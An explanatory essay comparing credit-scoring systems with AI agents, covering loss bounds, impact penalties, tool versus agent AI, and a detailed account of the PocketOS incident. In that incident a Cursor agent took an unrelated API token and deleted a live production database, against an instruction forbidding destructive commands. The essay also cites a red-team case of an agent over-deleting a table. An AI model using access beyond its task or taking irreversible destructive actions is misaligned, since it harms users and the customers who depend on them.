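# Bounded outputs and open-ended actions: how far can the errors of scoring systems and AI agents reach?

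## Scores, rankings, decisions and agents

A scoring system is a program that takes in facts about a case and only returns a number, a label or an ordering. Lenders use such programs to estimate who will repay, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, and antivirus companies use them to judge whether a file is malicious. An AI agent is a system that is given a goal and chooses and carries out its own steps towards it, usually through software tools. Many people think scoring systems are safer, because a wrong score seems able to harm only the decision that depends on it, while an agent might do damage nobody anticipated. A mortgage application and a small programming job illustrate what each kind of system does and introduce most of the terms people use to debate the difference.

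### From an application to a decision

When someone in the United States applies for a mortgage, the lender collects details of income, debts and the property, and orders a credit report, a record of how the applicant has handled earlier borrowing. A formula can turn that report into a credit score. *What is a credit score?*, an explainer from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as the likelihood of paying a loan back on time. The formula usually draws on bill-paying history, current unpaid debt, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, recent applications for credit, and any past collection, foreclosure or bankruptcy. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher one helps the applicant. A person has more than one score because the result varies with the formula, the data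 source and even the day of the calculation.

Statisticians often work with a score that is itself a probability. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard form:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X is what the lender can observe about an applicant and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 in this example if the borrower defaults. The score r(x) is the share of defaulters among all applicants with the same observed characteristics x, so a score of 0.25 means that one in four of them will default. No lender has enough past loans to count that share for every combination of income, debt and history, so a learning algorithm has to estimate it. Some scores involve no learning. For example, the body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, becomes a crude diabetes score when someone uses 30 as the threshold for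 high risk.

A score affects the applicant only when a loan officer or another program applies a decision rule to it, such as "refuse if the score is above 0.2". The right cut-off depends on how harmful two kinds of mistake are. In a false positive, the rule wrongly predicts a default, and the lender turns away someone who would have repaid. ("Positive" means that the rule predicts the event, even if the event is unwelcome.) In a false negative, the rule predicts repayment and the borrower defaults.

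Suppose a default costs the lender $8,000 on average, and losing a good customer costs it $2,000 in profit. If the probability of default is p, the expected cost of lending is p × $8,000 and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × $2,000. The two are equal at p = 0.2. For an applicant at 0.25, lending costs an expected $2,000 and refusing $1,500, so the lender refuses. At 0.15, the figures are $1,200 and $1,700, so it lends. If both mistakes cost the same, the best cut-off is 0.5. *Classification* works through this case first. The calculation leaves out the harm a mistaken refusal does to the applicant, unless the lender chooses to count it.

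Actual rules can have several cut-offs. *FHA Loan Requirements for 2026*, by Wood, Doyle and Jennings, gives two for mortgages that the US Federal Housing Administration insures. Borrowers need a credit score of at least 500, and a down payment of at least 10% if they score from 500 to 579 or 3.5% if they score 580 or more. On a $300,000 house, moving from 579 to 580 lowers the minimum down payment by $19,500.

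A scoring system may also return only an ordering. Gradient Institute's *Fairness Demo*, an interactive lesson, lines up loan applicants by score and grants loans to everybody on one side of a cut-off. An ordering carries less information than a set of probabilities. If a faulty model doubled every applicant's probability of default, the order would stay the same, but a rule that refuses everyone above 0.2 would turn away people whose true risk is 0.11. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, therefore checks both the order and the level of its system's predictions. *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024) describes one group of measures for whether the system rates the loans that go bad as riskier than the rest, and another for whether it predicts the right level of failures.

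Our applicant's file may well go to that system, Desktop Underwriter, next. The lender submits the application with the credit report. Desktop Underwriter weighs many risk factors together, none of which settles the result alone, and returns a recommendation. Schwartz and Threadgill name three: "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" and "Refer with Caution". Eligibility concerns whether the lender may deliver the loan to Fannie Mae. These labels are the recommendation's output space, the set of all results a system can return. However wrong the program's assessment of an applicant is, it still returns one of these labels.

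Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), part of its rulebook for lenders, treats the recommendation from Desktop Underwriter (DU) as separate from the decision to approve or refuse a loan, which it leaves to the lender. The lender must check the data and take action when an error in the credit report would justify a different outcome. If the report shows a foreclosure that DU missed, for example, the lender has to work out whether the loan meets the guidelines. Regulation B, the US federal rule against discrimination in lending, defines a credit scoring system more broadly in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically" and also determines, alone or together with other information, whether the applicant counts as creditworthy. The narrower sense, in which the score stops short of the decision, is more useful for asking how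 far an error can reach, because it separates the score from the person or system that acts on it.

The mortgage file has by now passed through a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each program's output is the next one's input. The credit bureau's database produces the report, the lender's loan software passes it on, and Desktop Underwriter turns the file into a recommendation. The endpoint is the last step, the one that changes something outside the computation. Here, the lender either pays out the loan or sends a letter of refusal. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that refuses has 30 days to send a notice, which must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

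### A task for an agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) characterise an agent by its environment and the actions it can take there, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button on a user's behalf. The software that lets an agent carry out its actions is called tools.

The AI company Anthropic describes in its documentation how its programming agent, Claude Code, might respond when a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are small programs that check whether the code in the file auth.ts behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens auth.ts and the test file, rewrites part of auth.ts, and runs the tests again. The agent messages the programmer only after all three pass, to report that it has fixed the bug.

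A language model and an ordinary program, called the harness, share this work. The model produces text, and the harness carries out the actions specified in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. No programmer sets the order of the steps. If the first test run had failed because of a missing software package, the agent might have installed the package and never touched auth.ts.

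The mortgage applicant's situation doesn't change until the endpoint, but the agent saves the new version of auth.ts to disk before the programmer reads anything about it. Bolin notes that because Codex's tool calls can modify the user's machine, the agent's "output" extends beyond its message.

An agent's action space is the set of all things it can do at a given moment. It can be large even when the agent has few tools. Bolin gives an example with four: a planning tool, a web search, a weather forecast and a shell, which runs commands on the computer. The shell accepts any command. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can likewise do whatever the user can do from the command line, including using package managers, system utilities and scripts. The user can shrink the action space by blocking particular tools, or can keep it wide and require the agent to ask before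 each edit and command.

A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for and the system's objective did not count. For example, while working to make the three tests pass, the agent might empty a database that a colleague's project also uses. The tests would pass and the agent's closing message would be accurate, but the colleague would lose a week's work. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the programmer can easily reverse the change to auth.ts, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on databases, outside services or live deployments. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when the user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake.

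By late 2026, agents of this sort are everyday software. Claude Code writes documentation, fixes bugs across many files, operates a web browser, connects to outside services and delegates parts of a job to other agents. A complex request can involve a chain of dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says a single turn could involve hundreds. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* cites survey data in which nearly half of respondents on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, use agents or plan to, though it adds that adoption does not prove maturity.

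The range of actions a system can take is separate from how closely it is supervised. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, and "autonomy" for how far it operates without its user. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which works through large volumes of sums in the background with no one watching, has low agency and high autonomy. A lender's program that sends out refusals straight from the scores has much the same combination. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) stress in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that agency also comes in degrees. They compare a search engine, whose user still has to find and read the papers, with a system that can compile the whole literature review from a topic alone.

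### How far an error can reach

A lender can list the two ways its rule may fail before the first applicant arrives, but the programmer can't make such a list for the agent, because the agent's steps depend on what it finds along the way. Details in both stories complicate this contrast, however. The CFPB notes that companies use credit scores to set interest rates and credit limits, and for tenant screening and insurance. A mistake in one credit report can therefore affect decisions about an applicant that the mortgage lender never sees.

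Claude Code, an AI agent, has a scoring system inside it. Recent versions start interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Such a classifier needs only two labels, "allow" and "block". If it wrongly returns "allow", the damage depends on the command that then runs, which could be anything the agent is able to do. Without tools, the language model that drives Claude Code can only return text.

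Is the harm a wrong score can do limited to the loan decision, while the harm an agent can do has no such limit?

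## The claim that a score can err only within its decision

The argument that a wrong score can harm only the loan decision has three premises:

1. The system returns only members of a set that its designers fixed in advance.
2. A result affects the world only through the decision it feeds.
3. That decision has a short list of options, and the people responsible for it know what each option does.

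The containment claim is that if all three premises are true, the worst possible error is a wrong option in some of the cases. For the mortgage applicant, premise 1 means that Desktop Underwriter can return only one of its labels. Premise 2 means that the label does nothing until the lender acts on it. Premise 3 means that the lender either lends or refuses, and knows what each mistake costs. A program that picked labels at random would also satisfy these premises, so the claim limits how far errors can reach but not how often they occur.

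This version of the argument is a reconstruction from several works, most of which discuss machines far more capable than a credit-scoring system.

### Where the premises come from

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, come closest to stating the conclusion. They write that systems that simply make recommendations to human users typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process, can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. The remark is two sentences long, in a discussion of growing autonomy, and "typically" and "relatively" make it weaker than the containment claim.

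Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had offered a reason for this view in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the relevant part, which circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he describes two programs that both start by calculating from the available data which action would most increase some quantity P. A "tool" then summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an "agent" executes the action. Google Maps, his example of a tool, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI would be "far more safe" as a tool than as an agent, but conceded that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the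 wrong option first.

This supports premise 2, because the result has to pass through a person, but not premise 1, because a tool's recommendation could be a plan of any length and content. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out this gap within days in *Tools versus agents*. Armstrong argues that the best plan for an ambitious goal would probably look like a series of instructions to run an algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician. Anyone choosing among such plans would depend on the tool's summaries of them, and a badly designed summary could be as dangerous as an agent. The objection has much less force against a spam filter, which one commenter brought up in reply, because a filter that can answer only "spam" or "not spam" cannot output a plan.

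Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a proposal to make AI safe by restricting its output in this way. Developers would treat an AI as a mathematical function from data to an output such as a classification probability, and people would review the answers and carry out any action themselves. For example, a system might classify chemical structures as useful or useless for making drugs, and doctors would run the trials. Gwern thinks the restriction would not last, because agents are more useful, but presents the argument for it as a question. If these systems can't act, "how can they do anything that humans do not approve of?" People can still approve of mistakes, as a lender does by following a wrong recommendation. The containment claim accepts this but holds that the consequences are limited.

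The rest of the argument appears in research on "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) reports the argument that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, which is premise 2. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) combine premises 1 and 3 in a design that lets the oracle choose only from a list of answers its builders believe to be safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". They warn, however, that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous together.

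The most developed recent proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system receives a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Its only "action" is computing such probabilities. Bengio and colleagues rest its safety mainly on its having no goals, and treat the narrow range of actions as a second safeguard. They also warn that a user could turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do next and then takes that action.

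*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, proves under stated assumptions that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof covers predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, as if they had a hidden goal, but not harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A bad credit score is usually an honest mistake, so even this proof does not establish the containment claim, which depends on its three premises and some arithmetic.

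### The most a lender can lose

Suppose a system handles n cases. In each case somebody picks an option, and a wrong option costs a certain amount compared with the right one. If ℓ_max is the largest such cost in any single case, then

total loss ≤ n × ℓ_max

The bound holds however the score goes wrong, whether the data is stale, the formula is backwards, or an attacker has chosen every output.

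Take a lender with 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default at a loss of $5,000 each and 9,000 would repay at a profit of $600 each. The lender's losses, compared with deciding correctly, are:

| | 1,000 who would default | 9,000 who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| **Lend** | $5,000 each | none |
| **Refuse** | none | $600 each |

The crude bound is 10,000 × $5,000, or $50 million. Counting each group separately gives a much tighter figure. The worst possible score would lead the lender to accept every applicant who will default and refuse every applicant who would repay, at a cost of

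1,000 × $5,000 + 9,000 × $600 = $10.4 million

Only $5 million of this is money the lender pays out and never recovers. The other $5.4 million is profit it would have made with perfect decisions. Without a score, it could lend to everybody and come out $400,000 ahead, so a bad enough score is worse than none. But even the worst score can't cost this lender more than $10.4 million on these applicants.

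The total loss depends as much on the number of cases as on the cost of each. The worst case is $1,040 per applicant, or $10.4 billion for ten million applicants. The formula also assumes that a mistake costs the same no matter how many others the lender has made. If the lender has only $4 million of its own money, a $5 million cash loss bankrupts it, and its staff and creditors then suffer losses that the table omits.

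The table also leaves out the costs to applicants. Someone who would have repaid but is refused may pay rent for another year or lose a deposit on a house, but the table shows only the lender's missing $600. Amodei and colleagues argue that designers try to avoid side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. A wrongful refusal imposes such a cost even though the lender's program has done nothing outside its task.

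If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,000, the worst case rises from $10.4 million to $37.4 million. Counting only its own losses, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 600/5,600, or about 11%. If it also counts the applicant's $3,000, the cut-off rises to 3,600/8,600, or about 42%, and an applicant with a 25% risk gets the loan. But default also hurts borrowers, who may lose their homes. If each default costs the borrower $10,000, the cut-off falls to about 19%, the same applicant is refused, and the worst case reaches $47.4 million.

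The bound still holds after all these additions if someone can identify everyone affected and set a maximum on what each person can lose. That condition is hard to meet. Premises 2 and 3 are both open to challenge, premise 2 because scores and rankings can change the behaviour they measure, and premise 3 where programs turn flags directly into penalties. In either case, some of the people harmed may have no column in the table because nobody foresaw that they would be affected.

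### What a short list of errors makes possible

A lender whose table is reasonably complete can list the possible mistakes before it opens for business. According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on how institutions manage the risks of their models, a credit scorecard's inputs, transformations and outputs are knowable when the institution adds the scorecard to its model inventory. Staff can therefore validate the scorecard at a single point in time and update the entry periodically. The paper argues that this arrangement fails for agents, partly because they may respond to identical prompts with different sequences of actions.

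The lender can also test the score by running it on old loans and counting the mistakes of each type, though the record is incomplete because nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. Testing an agent tells its owner less about how it will perform on the next task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt and can lose track of long tasks, and that this unreliability is still hard to characterise scientifically.

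A lender can build the cost of known mistakes into the interest rate. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would fail to recover, and the amount outstanding at default. If the applicants above each borrow $12,500 and the lender fails to recover 40% of a bad debt, a loan with a 10% probability of default has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.4 × $12,500 = $500.

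Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same formula to agents. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by a "blast radius", which replaces the amount outstanding. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the model to real data the central open problem. A lender can estimate its three quantities from years of loan records, but no comparable record exists for most of what an agent might do.

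*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is another attempt to price agents. It starts with a contract that lists the outside things that count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. An action has a price only if it changes something on that list in a way the agent can't quickly and cheaply undo. This restores a closed list by agreement, so the insurer can set a premium, but damage to anything the contract omits has no price.

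Finally, a person can appeal against a refusal. It has a date and a recipient, and the notice that US lenders must send gives the applicant a way to learn the reasons. An agent's bad decision may be harder to find. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that an agent that goes ahead despite missing information typically does so silently, with no log of its assumption and no moment at which a person could have stepped in. However, appeals also miss some scoring errors, because an applicant who gets a loan but should have been refused has no reason to complain until the payments become unaffordable.

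### A one-bit alarm

Imagine an early-warning program that reads radar data once a minute and returns either "attack" or "no attack". It is wired to a missile launcher, so "attack" fires the missiles. Premise 1 holds because the program has only two possible outputs, which is one bit. Premise 2 holds because the program can affect the world only through the wire. Premise 3 holds because there are two options and everyone involved knows what a launch does. The containment claim is therefore true of this program, even though one error could start a nuclear war.

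The loss bound is also correct here but useless. It depends on the number of cases and the largest loss in any one of them, not on the size of the output space. The practical benefits don't carry over well either. At one reading a minute, the program makes 525,600 decisions a year. If it raised a false alarm only once in ten million readings, the chance of an accidental launch within a year would still be about 5%, and engineers would need tens of millions of realistic trials to measure such a low rate. Nobody can appeal against a launch. Testing and appeals protect people when the system's owner can tolerate some mistakes and learn from them.

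Amodei and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for a way to penalise an AI system for having too much influence. One possible measure is "empowerment", the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. An agent that can press a button to cut off electricity to a million houses has only one bit of empowerment. An agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, even though the notes may harm nobody. By the same measure, a credit score with 551 possible values from 300 to 850 can carry about nine bits, nine times as much as the missile alarm.

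The alarm also falls outside the safety proof for the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues restrict that proof to harms that could not happen by chance and would take many coordinated errors, but a single wrong answer from the alarm is enough to cause harm when the missile launcher is connected.

### Number of outputs, size of harm and kind of harm

The containment claim is persuasive partly because it runs three properties together. One is how many different results a system can return. Another is how much damage the worst of them can do. The last is whether the damage is of a kind that somebody could have described beforehand. In a credit score all three happen to be favourable, but they come apart in other systems:

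| System | Possible outputs or actions | Worst single error | Can the owner describe the harm beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan cut-off | Two | $5,000 to the lender, more with the borrower's losses | Yes, for the people in the table |
| Alarm wired to missiles | Two | Nuclear war | Yes |
| Agent confined to a scratch folder | Practically unlimited | Loss of the folder's contents | Yes |
| Agent with a shell on a company's network | Practically unlimited | Depends on what the shell can reach | Only in part |

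The agent in the scratch folder can write any program, but if the confinement works and nobody uses the results, it can destroy only what is in the folder. An agent can therefore have many possible actions and still be able to cause only a small, familiar loss. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, similarly treats a move from constrained to unconstrained environments and a move from low-stakes to high-stakes tools as separate ways in which the risk can grow.

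Several authors argue that agents bring new kinds of harm as well as larger ones, though they differ on what is new. For Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a chatbot's failure is informational, because the user can notice the error and discard the answer before anything has changed. An agent's failure, they say, is operational, because it changes something that may be impossible to restore. This difference is real and, as they insist, "not merely one of severity", but it doesn't separate scores from agents. A lender's program that automatically sends refusals based on scores also acts before anyone can discard the score, although it has only two options and the lender listed both possible mistakes in advance.

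*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, bears more directly on the containment claim. It attributes a change in "the diversity and the nature of harms" partly to the way an agent's steps combine. Actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together, and there are too many combinations for anyone to check them all. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, lists agent risks that it considers absent from passive prediction systems. One is that an agent with permission to delete things may interpret an instruction too broadly.

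Even so, acting directly on the world is not enough to produce unforeseen kinds of harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, many of which work without supervision but affect only the product they are making. They also acknowledge that automated decisions can cause diffuse and long-term harms similar to those they expect from agents, which counts against dividing harms cleanly by type of system.

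Of the three properties, the kind of harm is where the containment claim most favors scoring systems. The harm may still be large, as the missile alarm shows, but where the claim's premises hold, the people in charge can know what kind of harm they are risking. Someone deciding whether to connect the alarm to the launcher can foresee the disaster and leave them unconnected. By contrast, a programmer who asks an agent to fix three failing tests may not know that the agent can reach a colleague's database.

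## What an open-ended action space adds

An agent can finish a task exactly as instructed and still damage something else, because its objective usually covers only the task. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 0.1 for each step. The straight route breaks the vase, takes five steps and scores 9.5, while the route around the vase takes seven steps and scores 9.3. The robot breaks the vase to gain 0.2 points, even if the vase is worth five million dollars. If the designers subtract one point for a broken vase, the straight route drops to 8.5 and the robot goes around. But they would also have to think of the electrical socket the robot could short out,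 the walls it could damage and everything else in the building.

A credit-scoring formula includes nothing about protecting vases either, but no score it can return would break one. An omission from an objective matters much more when the system can affect the thing omitted.

Designers of AI systems met a version of this difficulty decades ago in the frame problem, the problem of how to state everything an action does not change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone who wants to rule out side effects faces a similarly endless list of things an action should not change. Designers usually correct the reward when they notice unwanted behaviour, but this does not address damage they have neither foreseen nor noticed.

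### Penalising change

Researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general. They assume that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

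R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ × d(s_t, b_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designers wrote. The baseline b_t is usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The starting state would make a poor baseline, because the agent would resist every change, including those made by people.

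One version, attainable utility preservation, measures an action's impact by how much it alters the agent's ability to do other things. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the formula:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s, a₀)

The sums run over other tasks that the designers supply. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from task i if it took action a now and then worked only on that task, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing. The table applies the formula to the robot, using invented values for three other tasks and treating each route as a single action.

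| | Put flowers in the vase | Reach the far door | Put the box on a shelf | Penalty | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Straight route** | 0 | 8 | 6 | 10/24 ≈ 0.42 | 9.08 |
| **Around the vase** | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1/24 ≈ 0.04 | 9.26 |

The robot now goes around, although nobody wrote a rule about breakages. But the result depends on λ. At λ = 0.5 the straight route again scores higher, 9.29 to 9.28, and when λ is above about 223 the robot leaves the box where it is. Overman and Bayati note that the method offers no principled way to choose λ. It also requires the agent to work out the best achievable result on every extra task, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will still occur.

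Somebody also has to supply the extra tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state of the environment as a goal that someone might set next, all equally likely. This covers the vase automatically, since many of those states include an intact vase. They tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. A company's computer network has far too many possible states for its owner to describe them this way.

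The choice of baseline causes further problems. Doing nothing is not always safe, because an agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it stops steering. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start of the task can also lead it to undo its own work. In one example, an agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The agent then puts the vase back, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts saving it as a change.

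Restarting the baseline at every step removes this incentive but creates a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing more, so the new baseline includes the broken vase and the agent gets no further penalty for walking away.

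A penalty on change also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Lindner and colleagues argue that where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, nearly every action will look drastic. A penalty weight λ high enough to prevent damage may then prevent the agent from doing anything.

A recent method by Overman and Bayati keeps the comparison with a cautious alternative but replaces the parts that are hardest to compute. Several overseers, such as weaker AI models or simple checks, score both the proposed action and a safe fallback, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The program also adjusts λ, raising it after each violation and lowering it slightly after each harmless action. With a target violation rate of 5%, one violation raises λ as much as 19 harmless actions lower it. The long-run violation rate then stays at or below the target,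 provided that a large enough λ makes the agent choose the fallback and that the fallback is safe. But the program can count only the kinds of violation that someone has defined, so the guarantee does not cover other harms.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a way to price agents' actions. It gives each action its own fallback instead of using a single "do nothing" for all of them. The fallback for sending an email is saving a draft, and the fallback for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out.

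Other designers focus on whether an action can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this approach to the earlier penalties and cites POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Reversibility is often easier to judge than harm, but some tasks require irreversible steps. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, where a reward for reversibility does not distinguish breaking an egg from setting the kitchen on fire, because both are irreversible.

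### Counting outputs

A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, so with a limit on length it can produce only a finite number of texts. An agent built on such a model therefore satisfies premise 1 of the containment claim, that the system returns only members of a set its designers fixed in advance. Having many possible outputs is not enough to explain why agents cause unforeseen harm.

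An agent's set of possible action sequences can be smaller than a scoring system's set of possible outputs. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 30 steps has 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences, while a scoring system that ranks 100 items on a website can put them in 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, different orders.

The figure for the agent is too low, because a tool call usually contains text as well as the tool's name. A command of 100 characters, chosen from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, has about 10¹⁹⁸ possible forms. A ranking of 200 items has even more, about 10³⁷⁵. Either kind of system can have more possible outputs, depending on the lengths chosen for the example.

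The more important difference is in the interpreter, the program or person that turns an output into an effect. On the ranking website, the interpreter is the code that puts the first item in the top slot, the second below it, and so on. The 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders differ only in which item goes in which slot. Someone who knows the items and the page layout can therefore describe what a bad order would look like without checking every order, at least before considering how readers respond to it.

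A shell runs the text it receives as commands in a general-purpose language. One line can list the files in a folder, another can delete them, and another can download a new program. A command's effect also depends on which files exist, which credentials are on the machine and what those credentials allow on other companies' servers. To list everything an agent could do wrong, its owner would need an inventory of all this, and would have to update it whenever a colleague saved a new password to a file.

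An action space is open-ended when the interpreter accepts a general language and applies it to things that nobody has fully listed. The missile alarm didn't meet the first condition because it had only two outputs with fixed meanings, although its interpreter was dangerous. The agent in the scratch folder could write any program, but it didn't meet the second condition because its programs could act on almost nothing.

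The interpreter also explains Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's distinction between a chatbot's informational failures and an agent's operational ones. A language model might write the same deletion command as a chatbot or as an agent, but only the agent's harness would run it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a case from Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, in which a user wanted to "get rid of" one record and the agent deleted the whole database table.

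They add that uncertainty compounds over a long task. If an agent makes an unchecked assumption at its second step, the later steps build on it, and by then the agent may have made changes that limit which corrections are possible.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

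According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do so, it needed an API token, a key that lets a program send instructions to Railway. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

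The agent sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the token attached, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database. Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

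Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the deletion ran immediately with no way to undo it.

The accounts differ on two details. Crane wrote that customers could not limit what a Railway token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token but concedes that Railway had not made the right choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

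The rest depends largely on Crane's word, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose, the nine seconds and the effect on customers. Crane is also the source for a text that many news reports quoted as the agent's confession. According to this text, the model guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check. The text also quotes an instruction to the model never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent generated the text afterwards, when Crane asked it for an explanation, so it may not describe what actually led to the deletion.

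PocketOS had not anticipated that a staging task could end in a deleted database, although this is a familiar kind of harm and Railway warned in its documentation that the deletion would be permanent. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew the domain token could delete live data, and that they would never have stored it if they had.

It is unclear whether an impact penalty would have helped. If the agent predicted that only staging would change, a penalty based on its predictions would not have counted the loss of the live database. A rule against irreversible actions could still have blocked the request, because deleting a staging volume is also irreversible.

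### Were the permissions to blame?

Crane put much of the blame on Railway. Techzine also argues that the infrastructure made the agent's error much more damaging. On this view, an accident was bound to happen with or without AI, because the token had unlimited powers, the deletion request required no confirmation, and the backups disappeared along with the data.

A similar accident had happened eleven days earlier. A Railway customer had two conflicting storage volumes and deleted one with the same "volumeDelete" request. The customer reported that it was the wrong one and contained the company's live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through the website.

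After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour period to all such requests. If an agent made the same mistake now, the customer could reverse it, even with no change to the agent.

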